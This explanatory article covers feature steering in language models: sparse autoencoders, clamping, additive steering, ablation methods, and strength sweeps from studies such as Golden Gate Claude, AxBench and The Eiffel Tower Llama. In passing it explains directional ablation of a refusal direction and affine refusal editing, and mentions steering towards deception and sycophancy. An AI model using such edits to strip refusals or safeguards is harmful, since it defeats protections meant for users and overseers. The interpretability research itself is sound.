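# Clamping, adding and removing features in language models, and how strongly to intervene

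## What is a feature, and what does it mean to intervene on one?

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it runs. The researcher looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as a bridge, a programming error or flattery, and then strengthens, weakens or deletes that pattern partway through the computation. The prompt and the model's learned weights stay the same. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

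The best-known example is a pattern that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported it among millions of such patterns extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The week the paper came out, in May 2024, Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours with this one pattern turned up. The company had not retrained the model or given it hidden instructions to play a bridge. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, lists typical results. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

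### The residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produce it by predicting one token after another. Almost all of them are transformers. For each token, a transformer carries a vector, which is a long list of numbers, up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. The running vector is called the residual stream, or h for short. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of it as a channel that all layers share.

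Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. Both parts only add to h, so the vector at any layer is the token's starting embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added up to that point, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token from those scores.

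A change at a single layer can affect every later layer, because whatever a researcher adds to h at layer 20 stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Doubling the addition need not double its effect, though, because the layers rescale h and then apply nonlinear functions to it.

### Concepts as directions

A concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge usually doesn't correspond to a single number in h, such as one neuron that responds to the bridge and to nothing else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect the individual coordinates of the residual stream to have their own meanings, because no operation in the transformer singles them out. Barez and colleagues point out that one could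 rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the relevant computation.

So researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector d of length 1 in the same space as h. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction d such that the component of h along d measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of d to h pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. A direction could be useful for reading a concept from h but not for writing it into h, or the reverse, which is a large part of why researchers run interventions.

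If every concept is to have its own direction, a model needs far more directions than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that models use directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once, but it causes some interference, so pushing h along the bridge direction also moves it a little along others.

Barez and colleagues treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation and cite a fair number of counterexamples, including algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations and features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

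### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train separately on a very large number of activations from one place in the model. It rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each entry in the dictionary is a feature. The SAE learns the dictionary from the activations, without a list of concepts from researchers.

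The SAE has an encoder, which measures how active each feature is. For feature number i:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · h + aᵢ)

The vector wᵢ holds the feature's encoder weights, and the dot product wᵢ · h is a single number that grows as h extends further in the direction of wᵢ. The encoder bias aᵢ is a learned constant that shifts how large the dot product must be before the feature counts as active. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, fᵢ(h), is the feature activation.

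The decoder then puts the vector back together:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, b is the decoder bias (a vector that is the same for every token), and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector of length 1 that the feature contributes. The sum runs over every feature in the dictionary, though most of the terms are zero. The encoder weights wᵢ and the decoder direction dᵢ are different learned vectors and can point in different directions. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce.

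Training minimises the squared length of that error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The first term favours accuracy, and the second drives most activations to zero, which is what "sparse" means. Fixing the length of dᵢ at 1 prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate, which would not make it any sparser. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiply them into both the penalty and the activation, which has the same effect.

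The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% in the error. An intervention that passed only the reconstruction to the later layers would lose that variance as well as making the intended change. They therefore kept the error and added it back unaltered.

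The dictionary also doesn't include everything the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature SAE corresponds to two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one, so switching off one San Francisco feature is a different intervention in each SAE.

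In the usual designs, feature activations never fall below zero. The ReLU in the encoder equation above guarantees this. JumpReLU, a common alternative, keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold the SAE learns for that feature, and TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. This convention fits the idea that a feature is either present to some degree or absent. A text can be very much about the Golden Gate Bridge or not about it at all, but it is hard to say what a negative amount would mean.

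*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows mathematically that all three designs favour few active features and forbid negative values. It argues that forbidding negative values splits two-sided concepts, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, into two separate features, or loses one side. The paper's own design keeps the values of largest magnitude whatever their sign, and one of its features is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". In an ordinary SAE, the restriction applies only to the encoder, so a researcher can still add a negative multiple of dᵢ to h, as Templeton and colleagues sometimes did.

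### From a label to a test

An SAE's features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers look for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. Feature 31164353 in the largest Sonnet dictionary is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature because its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. It also activates on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The label fits the weaker activations less well, as some of them are on other monuments and similar bridges.

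Labelling a feature correctly can require testing it on several kinds of input. Another Sonnet feature fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program and on similar bugs in two other programming languages. It did not fire on a misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so Templeton and colleagues labelled it "code error".

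A feature's maximum activation is the highest activation it reaches on a reference dataset, and researchers often express other activations as multiples of it. A raw activation of 8 is hard to interpret, since one feature may peak at 9 and another at 90. Describing an activation as ten times the maximum at least makes clear that it is far above anything the feature reached on the dataset.

Templeton and colleagues state that a feature could respond to something consistently and still have no function in the model. SAE training cannot show whether a feature has a function, because it optimizes for accurate and sparse reconstructions without measuring how features affect what the model writes next. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage. Because a feature's effects on the output were not used to find it, they can serve as a separate check on its label.

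### Intervening on the forward pass

To run that check, a researcher sends a prompt through the model as usual up to the chosen layer, changes h there, and lets the remaining layers run on the altered vector. One such run through the layers is called a forward pass. The model picks its next token from the resulting scores and appends it to the text, and the procedure repeats for each later token. The researcher then compares the text with what the same model writes without the change.

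Templeton and colleagues altered h at every token position, whereas *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) altered it only at the last one. The same strength is therefore a bigger intervention in some papers than in others.

Researchers change h in three basic ways. Clamping sets the bridge feature's activation to a chosen value, such as ten times its maximum, whatever the text is about. Additive steering adds a fixed multiple of the bridge direction to whatever amount is already in h. Ablation removes the bridge feature, so later layers process a sentence about San Francisco without its contribution.

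The researcher must therefore choose a mode and a strength, and either choice can reverse the conclusion about a feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on one token and 0 on another. Clamping it to 5 weakens it on the first token and strengthens it on the second, while adding 5 units of its direction shifts both tokens in the same direction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses addition for this reason. Ablation sets a feature to zero, so it has no effect where the feature is already at zero. If the bridge feature is at zero while the model writes a soup recipe, ablating it there doesn't show whether it matters in a text about San Francisco.

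Strength matters at least as much. When Templeton and colleagues clamped features to values within the range that ordinary text produces, they typically saw no interesting effect. When they clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Values as extreme as a hundred times the maximum, positive or negative, typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over. A researcher who tried only one of these settings could therefore call a feature inert, effective or destructive. The team mostly worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum, but there is no standard setting, because the strength needed for an interesting effect differed from feature to feature.

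## What exactly do clamping, adding and removing do to an activation?

Every intervention on a single feature makes the same kind of change. It moves h some distance along the feature's decoder direction:

h′ = h + a·d

Here a, without a subscript, is a single positive or negative number, the size of the move (the encoder bias aᵢ is a different quantity). Because d has length 1, h moves by exactly |a|, forwards along d if a is positive and backwards if it is negative. The part of h at right angles to d stays as it was. The modes differ only in the rule that sets a:

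- Additive steering: a = α
- Clamping: a = c − f(h)
- Zero ablation: a = −f(h)
- Projection ablation: a = −(d · h)

Addition uses the same a on every token. Under the other rules, a depends on the activation h, so choosing c for a clamp does not determine how far any particular token will move. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) make the same distinction between steering, which they write as a fixed edit, and ablation, whose edit varies from prompt to prompt.

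### Where the clamping rule comes from

The code for clamping usually looks more elaborate than c − f(h). In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the procedure they took from Templeton and colleagues. They run the encoder on h to get all the feature activations, and subtract the reconstruction ĥ from h to get the reconstruction error. They then set the chosen feature's activation to c, decode the edited activations, add the error back and pass the result to the rest of the model. They do this on every token, including the special start-of-text token.

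The decoder is a sum with one term per feature, so overwriting one activation changes one term, from f(h)d to c·d. The edited reconstruction is ĥ + (c − f(h))d. Adding the error then cancels ĥ:

h′ = ĥ + (c − f(h))d + (h − ĥ) = h + (c − f(h))d

The other features and the decoder bias have dropped out. Poor reconstruction by the SAE therefore does no damage of its own here, as long as the researcher keeps the reconstruction error. Only the accuracy of f and d for this feature matters.

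It also follows that the program needs only one feature's encoder weights, bias and decoder direction, not the whole SAE. TopK SAEs are an exception. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, that the program has to load the entire encoder for these SAEs, because whether a feature is among the k largest depends on all the others.

If the researcher discards the error, the result is

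h′ = h + (c − f(h))d − (h − ĥ)

The last term doesn't depend on which feature is chosen, and it doesn't shrink as c approaches f(h), so even clamping a feature at its existing value would change the activation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, where the error accounted for up to 35% of the variance, this unintended change could easily be larger than the intended one. A better baseline for this method is the model running on the unedited reconstruction ĥ, because a comparison with the original model mixes the two changes.

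The change in an SAE feature's raw activation equals the distance h moves only if the feature's decoder vector has length 1. For example, replacing an activation of 2 with 5 moves h by three times the vector's length. Guo and colleagues account for this by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector before they define the edit.

### The same edits on two tokens

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the decoder direction is d = (1, 0), so the first coordinate of h is its component along d. The encoder has weights (0.9, 0.2), a bias of −1 and a ReLU.

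Token 1 has h = (3, 4). The encoder computes a feature activation of 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 2.5. Token 2 has h = (−1, 4). The encoder computes −0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = −1.1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

| Intervention | a on token 1 | Token 1 becomes | a on token 2 | Token 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | (−1, 4) |
| Add 5 | +5 | (8, 4) | +5 | (4, 4) |
| Clamp at 5 | +2.5 | (5.5, 4) | +5 | (4, 4) |
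| Clamp at 1 | −1.5 | (1.5, 4) | +1 | (0, 4) |
| Zero ablation | −2.5 | (0.5, 4) | 0 | (−1, 4) |
| Projection ablation | −3 | (0, 4) | +1 | (0, 4) |

Addition shifts both tokens by the same amount, so the tokens, which start 4 apart along d, are still 4 apart afterwards. Clamping makes the feature's contribution the same on both tokens, so the gap shrinks to 1.5. The remaining gap comes from the part of the first coordinate that the feature didn't contribute, which is 0.5 on token 1 and −1 on token 2. Zero ablation leaves only these values in that coordinate, and clamping at c is the same as zeroing the feature and then adding c units of d.

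For the same number, clamping and addition differ by f(h), the feature's activation before the edit. On token 2 this is zero, so both give (4, 4). An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, and there the two edits are identical. Where the feature is active, they differ by at most one maximum activation on text like the reference dataset. At a steering factor of 10, addition moves every token by ten times the maximum activation, and clamping moves it by between nine and ten times. The choice between them should matter most at mild strengths, around the maximum activation or below.

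The difference between adding and clamping can grow a little during generation. Once a steered model has started writing about the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge feature activates on those words even without steering. Adding then increases that natural activation by α, while clamping keeps the total at c.

### When a clamp pushes both ways

Clamping at 1 lowers the feature's activation on token 1 and raises it on token 2. Clamping to c changes the activation by c − f(h), which is positive when f(h) is below c and negative when it is above. Any c inside the feature's natural range therefore strengthens the feature in some contexts and weakens it in others.

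*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses addition, which avoids these sign flips. It scores each feature partly on how consistently steering shifts the model's next-token scores in the same direction across contexts. The contexts include texts that activate the feature strongly and texts that don't activate it at all. Under a mild clamp, a feature whose effects are consistent under addition could look erratic on that mix because the edit had changed sign. In the example, the moves of −1.5 and +1 average −0.25, so an experiment that reports only the mean effect could also miss two substantial effects in opposite directions.

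Sign flips are a problem for clamps that set c below the feature's maximum activation on the reference dataset. If c is above that maximum, the sign can't flip on that dataset, because f(h) never reaches c. The Golden Gate clamp, for example, set c to ten times the maximum.

One-sided clamping gets rid of the flips at any strength by raising the activation only if it is below c:

a = max(c − f(h), 0)

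With c = 1, token 1 stays at (3, 4) and token 2 moves to (0, 4). Wu and colleagues called this "minimum clamping", and it made no significant difference to steering in their tests. Replacing max with min in the formula gives a cap, which lowers activations above c to c and leaves the rest unchanged.

The clamping formulas printed in *AxBench* omit the encoder's bias and activation function, which matters to anyone using them to reproduce the experiments. The paper includes both when it defines how an SAE detects a concept. The printed formula gives token 1 an activation of 3.5 instead of 2.5, and token 2 an activation of −0.1 instead of 0. Clamping at 5 would then move token 1 by 1.5 instead of 2.5, and token 2 by 5.1 instead of 5.

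### Zero, mean and projection ablation

Zero ablation is clamping with c = 0. On an ordinary SAE feature, it can only lower the activation or leave it unchanged, so the sign of the change never flips, but it depends on the encoder detecting the concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can be correct while the encoder fails to activate on inputs where the concept is present. Zeroing the feature does nothing on those inputs. Adding its direction could still work, because addition doesn't use the encoder.

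The dependence on the encoder also changes what an average effect measures. Let s(h) be how fast some output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, rises as h moves along d. A small edit that adds a·d to h changes that output by about a·s(h). Averaged over prompts, addition changes the output by about α times the average of s(h), while zero ablation changes it by about minus the average of f(h)·s(h). Only prompts where the feature is active contribute to the second average.

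Suppose a feature fires on one prompt in ten, and the output responds to movement along the feature's direction d only on the other nine. Adding d then has a clear effect on average, while zeroing the feature has none. Guo and colleagues isolate this as a separate term in their analysis, the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it. The term is zero when the edit is the same on every prompt. They also steer at the final token but ablate at every token after the first, which is another reason not to expect addition and ablation to have equal and opposite effects.

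Mean ablation replaces the feature's activation with its average r over a reference dataset:

a = r − f(h)

Mean ablation is meant to remove the information about where a feature is active while leaving the feature at a typical level overall. If the two example tokens were the whole dataset, the reference value r would be 1.25, and mean ablation would give (1.75, 4) and (0.25, 4). It therefore adds some of the feature to a token that had none. For most SAE features, the amount added is tiny. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, with an average activation of 5 when it fires, has a mean of 0.005, so mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. The two methods differ more for features that are active much of the time. Guo and colleagues let r vary by token position, so it can reflect that a feature is usually strong at the end of a prompt, for example.

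Projection ablation doesn't use the encoder. It removes the whole component of h along d, and several things contribute to that component:

d · h = f(h) + Σⱼ fⱼ(h)(dⱼ · d) + d · b + d · (h − ĥ)

The sum runs over all the other features. Because of superposition, most of them also have a small component along d. The last two terms come from the decoder bias and the reconstruction error. On token 1, projection removes 3 units, of which 2.5 come from the feature and 0.5 from these other terms. If a feature for suspension bridges overlaps with the Golden Gate direction, projection also removes the overlapping part of that feature's contribution.

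On token 2 the feature was inactive, but projection still raised h from −1 to 0. This is odd for a removal, though it follows from the definition, because projection removes negative components as well as positive ones, regardless of what they represent.

Projection needs only a direction, so researchers often use it without an SAE and call it directional ablation. They commonly take the direction from the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. Zhu and colleagues include an adjustable factor α, setting a = −α(d · h). An α of 1 removes the whole component, 0.5 removes half of it, and 2 reverses its sign. They apply the edit at every layer, which prevents later layers from restoring the component. After an SAE ablation at a single layer, later layers can still restore it.

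### Removing to zero or to an average

Projection sets the component along d to zero, which may not be the neutral amount of the concept. If ordinary activations average 20 along d, a component of zero is far from what the later layers usually receive. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that projection removes the linearly accessible information about the concept without guaranteeing that the resulting vector is meaningful. The paper reports that one model produced nonsense under the edit.

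Affine concept editing, the method that paper proposes, moves the component to a reference average instead. *Centered Ablation* (2026) describes it as projection re-anchored at the mean activation on benign prompts. With μ for that mean, the rule is

a = d · μ − d · h

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, which here is d · μ. Affine editing resembles mean ablation, since both replace a varying amount with an average. But mean ablation replaces only the feature activation that the encoder measures and leaves anything else along d in place, while affine editing sets the entire component along d. If μ were the average of the two example tokens, affine editing would make both (1, 4), whereas mean ablation left them 1.5 apart.

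*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* also discusses a version that projects out the component and then adds a fixed vector r along the same direction. This sets the component to the length of r on every token, so it is effectively a clamp that doesn't need an encoder. Papers on steering use "clamping" for both this edit and the SAE version, but the two give different results. Clamping the component at 5 gives (5, 4) on both tokens, while clamping the feature activation at 5 gives (5.5, 4) on the first token and (4, 4) on the second.

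### Clamping below zero

When Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature below zero, the decoder adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction. In the example, at c = −2, token 1 moves by −4.5 along that direction to (−1.5, 4), and token 2 moves by −2 to (−3, 4).

Negative clamping therefore also changes tokens where the feature was inactive, which zero ablation leaves alone, and pushes each of them backwards by the full |c|. A conditional version applies the negative value only where the feature fires, so it leaves token 2 unchanged. Zhu and colleagues use this version in a test of unlearning, where the aim is to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its performance on other subjects. The condition suits this aim because most of what the model reads has nothing to do with biology.

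Feature activations are never negative naturally, but the component along d can be. For example, token 2 starts at −1. Clamping token 1 at −0.5 moves it to (0, 4), as projection does, so a mildly negative clamp may only remove what zeroing left behind. The effect of a strongly negative clamp is much less clear. It might push the model towards an opposite concept, if the model stores one in that direction, or towards something unrelated that happens to lie there.

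AbsTopK features can be positive or negative, and training gives the negative values a meaning. The rules for a stay the same, but their effects change. For the feature that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman", zero is the middle of the range. Zero ablation therefore lowers its activation on "man" and raises it on "woman", and a negative clamp can stay within the values the feature takes on ordinary text.

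Zhu and colleagues found some benefit from this in steering. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, steering at layer 18 raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.4 points with AbsTopK and by 2.3 and 2.1 points with the other designs. The gaps are modest, and AbsTopK didn't do best on every measure, but the results are consistent with the argument that one-sided features lose something useful for control.

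An SAE called "top-k" can still have negative feature activations. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers image models, uses one that keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. Researchers can also get the sign wrong when they match a learned direction to a known concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares directions by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so d and −d match equally well. The first version of its steering code then pushed every match in the positive direction, even where the learned direction was the reverse of the concept. The corrected code keeps the sign of each match.

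### Why the encoder may not return c

It seems natural to check a clamp by running the encoder again on h′ and looking for c. In general it won't be there. Write u for the encoder's output before the ReLU. Moving h by a along d changes it to

u′ = u + a(w · d)

where w is the vector of encoder weights. In the example w · d is 0.9, so each unit written along d raises the reading by only 0.9. After clamping at 5, the encoder reads 4.75 on token 1 and 3.4 on token 2.

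Part of the shortfall comes from w · d being less than 1. On token 2, the rest comes from the ReLU. The feature activation there was 0, but u was −1.1, so the edit had to raise u by 1.1 before the reading could rise above zero. A weak clamp may not raise u enough. Clamping at 1 puts token 2 at (0, 4), where u′ is −0.2 and the encoder still reads 0. Zero ablation can leave the reading too high. It puts token 1 at (0.5, 4), where the encoder reads 0.25, and a second round of zeroing would move the token again.

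The new reading must also exceed the threshold in a JumpReLU encoder or be among the k largest in a TopK encoder. The edit along d changes the readings of other features too.

Jørgensen and Hansen give a reason to expect the encoder and decoder vectors to differ. The encoder detects a signal, and the best weights for doing so may partly cancel out other things that tend to come with it. The decoder generates the activation, so its vector is the more natural choice for representing the concept itself. A failed re-encoding check is not evidence that the clamp failed, because the language model's later layers never use the SAE's encoder. They receive h′, which contains exactly the change the researcher made.

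## How do the effect and the coherence of the text change as strength increases?

As the strength of an intervention increases, the concept usually appears more often in the text, but the text gets worse. Beyond some strength the concept tends to fade too, because the model produces meaningless repetition, such as a single syllable over and over. Researchers therefore need at least one measure of how much the concept appears in the text and another of the text's quality.

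### Three scores and their harmonic mean

Wu and colleagues use three measures in AxBench. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, reads each steered response and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of them:

- Concept score: how well the response incorporates the concept.
- Instruction score: how closely the response relates to what the user asked.
- Fluency score: how natural the writing is.

The judge gets a separate prompt for each score and writes a short explanation before giving the number. Wu and colleagues also tried using a single prompt to get one overall rating, but the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They need the fluency score because a steered model can produce fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction but make no sense.

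They then take the harmonic mean. For a concept score C, an instruction score I and a fluency score F, the overall score is

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and S is zero if any of the scores is zero. Four invented responses show how this differs from an ordinary average:

| Response | C | I | F | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that never mentions the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
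| Passable answer with an awkward mention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good answer with a natural mention, slightly clumsy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish full of words for the concept | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary average ranks the answer that ignores the concept above the passable one. An unsteered model routinely gives answers that ignore the concept, so a researcher who used the ordinary average to pick a strength could end up choosing no steering at all. With the harmonic mean, a zero on any one measure makes the whole score zero.

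However, S is a coarse measure. Because each rating is a whole number, S can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A response that fails in one respect scores 0, the same as one that fails in all of them, and a small improvement can raise a response's score from 0 to 1 or more.

### The AxBench curves

AxBench covers two small open chat models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Wu and colleagues steered the 2B model at layer 10 or 20 and the 9B model at layer 20 or 31, with 500 concepts for each layer. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection. The concepts are the labels of the SAEs' features on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish and test SAE features. Language models wrote most of these labels.

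For each concept, the team drew ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, and generated a response of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at 14 steering factors. This gave 140 responses per concept and 70,000 per layer for each method. The main SAE results use additive steering, where the strength α is the steering factor times the feature's maximum activation. For a clamping variant, the paper lists factors from 0.4 to 100, half of them 4 or below.

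As the factor increases, the average instruction score falls steadily for every steering method. The concept score rises and then falls in the earlier layers, but in the later layers it mostly keeps rising up to the largest factors.

The wording of the judge's prompts may account for some of that difference. The judge is told to ignore grammar and logical coherence when scoring the concept, so a string of related words can still earn points after the text stops forming sentences. A concept score that is still rising at a factor of 100 is therefore not evidence that the text is readable. If features in later layers affect the choice of the next word more directly, intervening on them strongly could keep producing such strings.

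For the headline comparison, the team picked the best factor for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. The results below are therefore averages at the best strength found for each concept, out of a possible 2:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
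| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

The prompting baseline adds an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns a direction from labelled examples by training it to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. Difference in means uses the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept as its direction.

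The SAE average of 0.165 means that at least 83.5% of the responses scored 0, since every other response scored at least 1. A response that scored 0 had no trace of the concept, no relation to the instruction, or no fluency. The scores were this low even though the team had tuned the strength for each concept.

If a feature's label is inaccurate, the response gets a low concept score whatever the steering factor. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor results to the automatic labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Some labels in the paper are also very vague, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", and it is hard to imagine what a response strongly steered towards that should look like. For the 2B model there was a further mismatch, because the team had to steer the chat version with SAEs trained on the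 base model.

To get around bad feature labels, the team used labelled examples to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept. These features were better at recognising the concepts in text but no better at adding them, scoring 0.157, slightly below the original features.

The curves for ReFT-r1 suggest that the trade-off also depends a lot on the direction. At any given instruction score, ReFT-r1 reached the highest concept score of all the steering methods. If the decline in instruction-following depended only on how far h was moved, a better direction wouldn't have helped this much.

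### One feature on Llama 3.1 8B

An average over 500 concepts can hide what happens to any one of them. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) studied a single feature while trying to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The feature is in layer 15 of 32, and its strongest activations are all on mentions of the Eiffel Tower. Its maximum activation is 4.77.

In early trials on Neuronpedia, the effect of a given strength depended heavily on the prompt. When asked who it was, the steered model answered at α = 8 that it was a large metal structure, and at α = 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for ideas for starting a business, it clearly mentioned the tower at α = 11 but showed no obvious effect at α = 8, except perhaps a slight leaning towards French food and culture.

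Louapre chose the range of α for a systematic test by comparing α with the norm (length) of h. In this model, the typical norm grows roughly in line with the layer number and is about 15 at layer 15. The test ran from no steering to α = 14, with 50 AlpacaEval prompts at each strength and answers of up to 256 tokens. A newer judge model, GPT-OSS, scored the answers on the same three measures as in AxBench.

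Louapre added three measures that don't need a judge. Repetition is the share of three-token sequences in the answer that repeat earlier ones. Surprise is how improbable the answer's tokens are, on average, under the unsteered model. The third measure is whether the word "Eiffel" appears in the answer.

The strengths fell into three ranges:

- Below 5, the answers were almost the same as those of the unsteered model. The concept score was zero, while instruction and fluency stayed near 2.
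- Between 5 and 10, the concept score rose, and instruction and fluency dropped rather abruptly. The threshold was at about 7 to 9, which is roughly half the typical norm at that layer.
- Above 10, the concept score fell again. Instruction and fluency went to zero as the model produced output such as a long row of the letter E.

The sudden drop is compatible with the steady decline in AxBench, because features may have thresholds at different strengths. A few more concepts would then cross their thresholds at each increase in strength, so the average over 500 concepts would decline gradually even if each concept dropped suddenly. An averaged curve is therefore a poor guide to how far one feature's strength can move from a good setting before the results get worse.

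The strength with the best harmonic mean was 8.5, or 1.8 times the maximum activation, while the unsteered model had the best ordinary average. In the sweep, a strength of 8.5 gave a concept score of about 0.75, an instruction score of 1.5, a fluency score of 1.0 and an overall score of about 0.45. This optimum is approximate because Louapre describes the harmonic-mean curve as very noisy, even with 50 prompts at each point.

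A larger test at α = 8.5 used 400 other prompts and allowed answers of up to 512 tokens. For comparison, the unsteered model got a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model scored 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency, with an overall score of 0.44. The prompted model scored 1.55 for fluency and 1.67 overall. The steered model's concept score was higher than in the sweep and its fluency score was lower. The longer answers may explain both changes, since they give the model more chances to mention the tower and to get stuck repeating itself.

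The overall score of 0.44 is less than half the harmonic mean of the three separate averages (1.03, 1.35 and 0.78), which is 1.0, because the overall score is calculated for each answer before averaging. Some answers were fluent but didn't mention the tower, while others mentioned it but were incoherent. The separate averages partly hide these failures, since an answer that fails on one measure can still raise the average on another. By the same reasoning as before, at most 44% of the steered answers avoided a zero.

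The measures that don't need a judge were useful mainly for detecting damage. Across the sweep, repetition had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction scores, so a simple program can detect most of the breakdown. Repetition had no correlation with the concept score. Surprise rose when the tower appeared (a correlation of 0.57 with the concept score) and also when fluency fell (−0.67), so a high value could mean that the steering was working or that it had damaged the text. The word count was a rough measure, with a correlation of only 0.45 with the judge's concept score, because an answer can refer to the tower without naming it.

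Steering with the Eiffel Tower feature made the output incoherent at far lower steering factors than those that worked in Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times the feature's maximum activation. The same multiple here would be an α of about 48, around three times the norm of the whole activation. Louapre found that an α above 20 almost always gave gibberish, and has no explanation for why so much stronger steering worked in Sonnet. One possibility is that the bridge feature's maximum activation was small compared with the norm of Sonnet's activations. If so, the two settings would be much closer as fractions of the norm than as steering factors.

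A landmark is probably an easy concept to steer towards, because a writer can mention it in almost any context and a judge can recognise it at once. The overall score of 0.44 isn't directly comparable with the 0.165 in AxBench, both for this reason and because the model, SAEs and judge are different.

### Fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested many more kinds of target. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, characters such as a pirate, formatting styles, imitations of public figures, and undesirable behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They computed each direction as the difference in mean activations between prompts meant to produce the target behaviour and prompts meant to produce the opposite or neutral behaviour, rather than using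 SAE features.

The coefficients ranged from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Each score is the average of the numbers GPT-4.1 might have written, weighted by their probabilities, so it can change more gradually than a score on the three-point scale.

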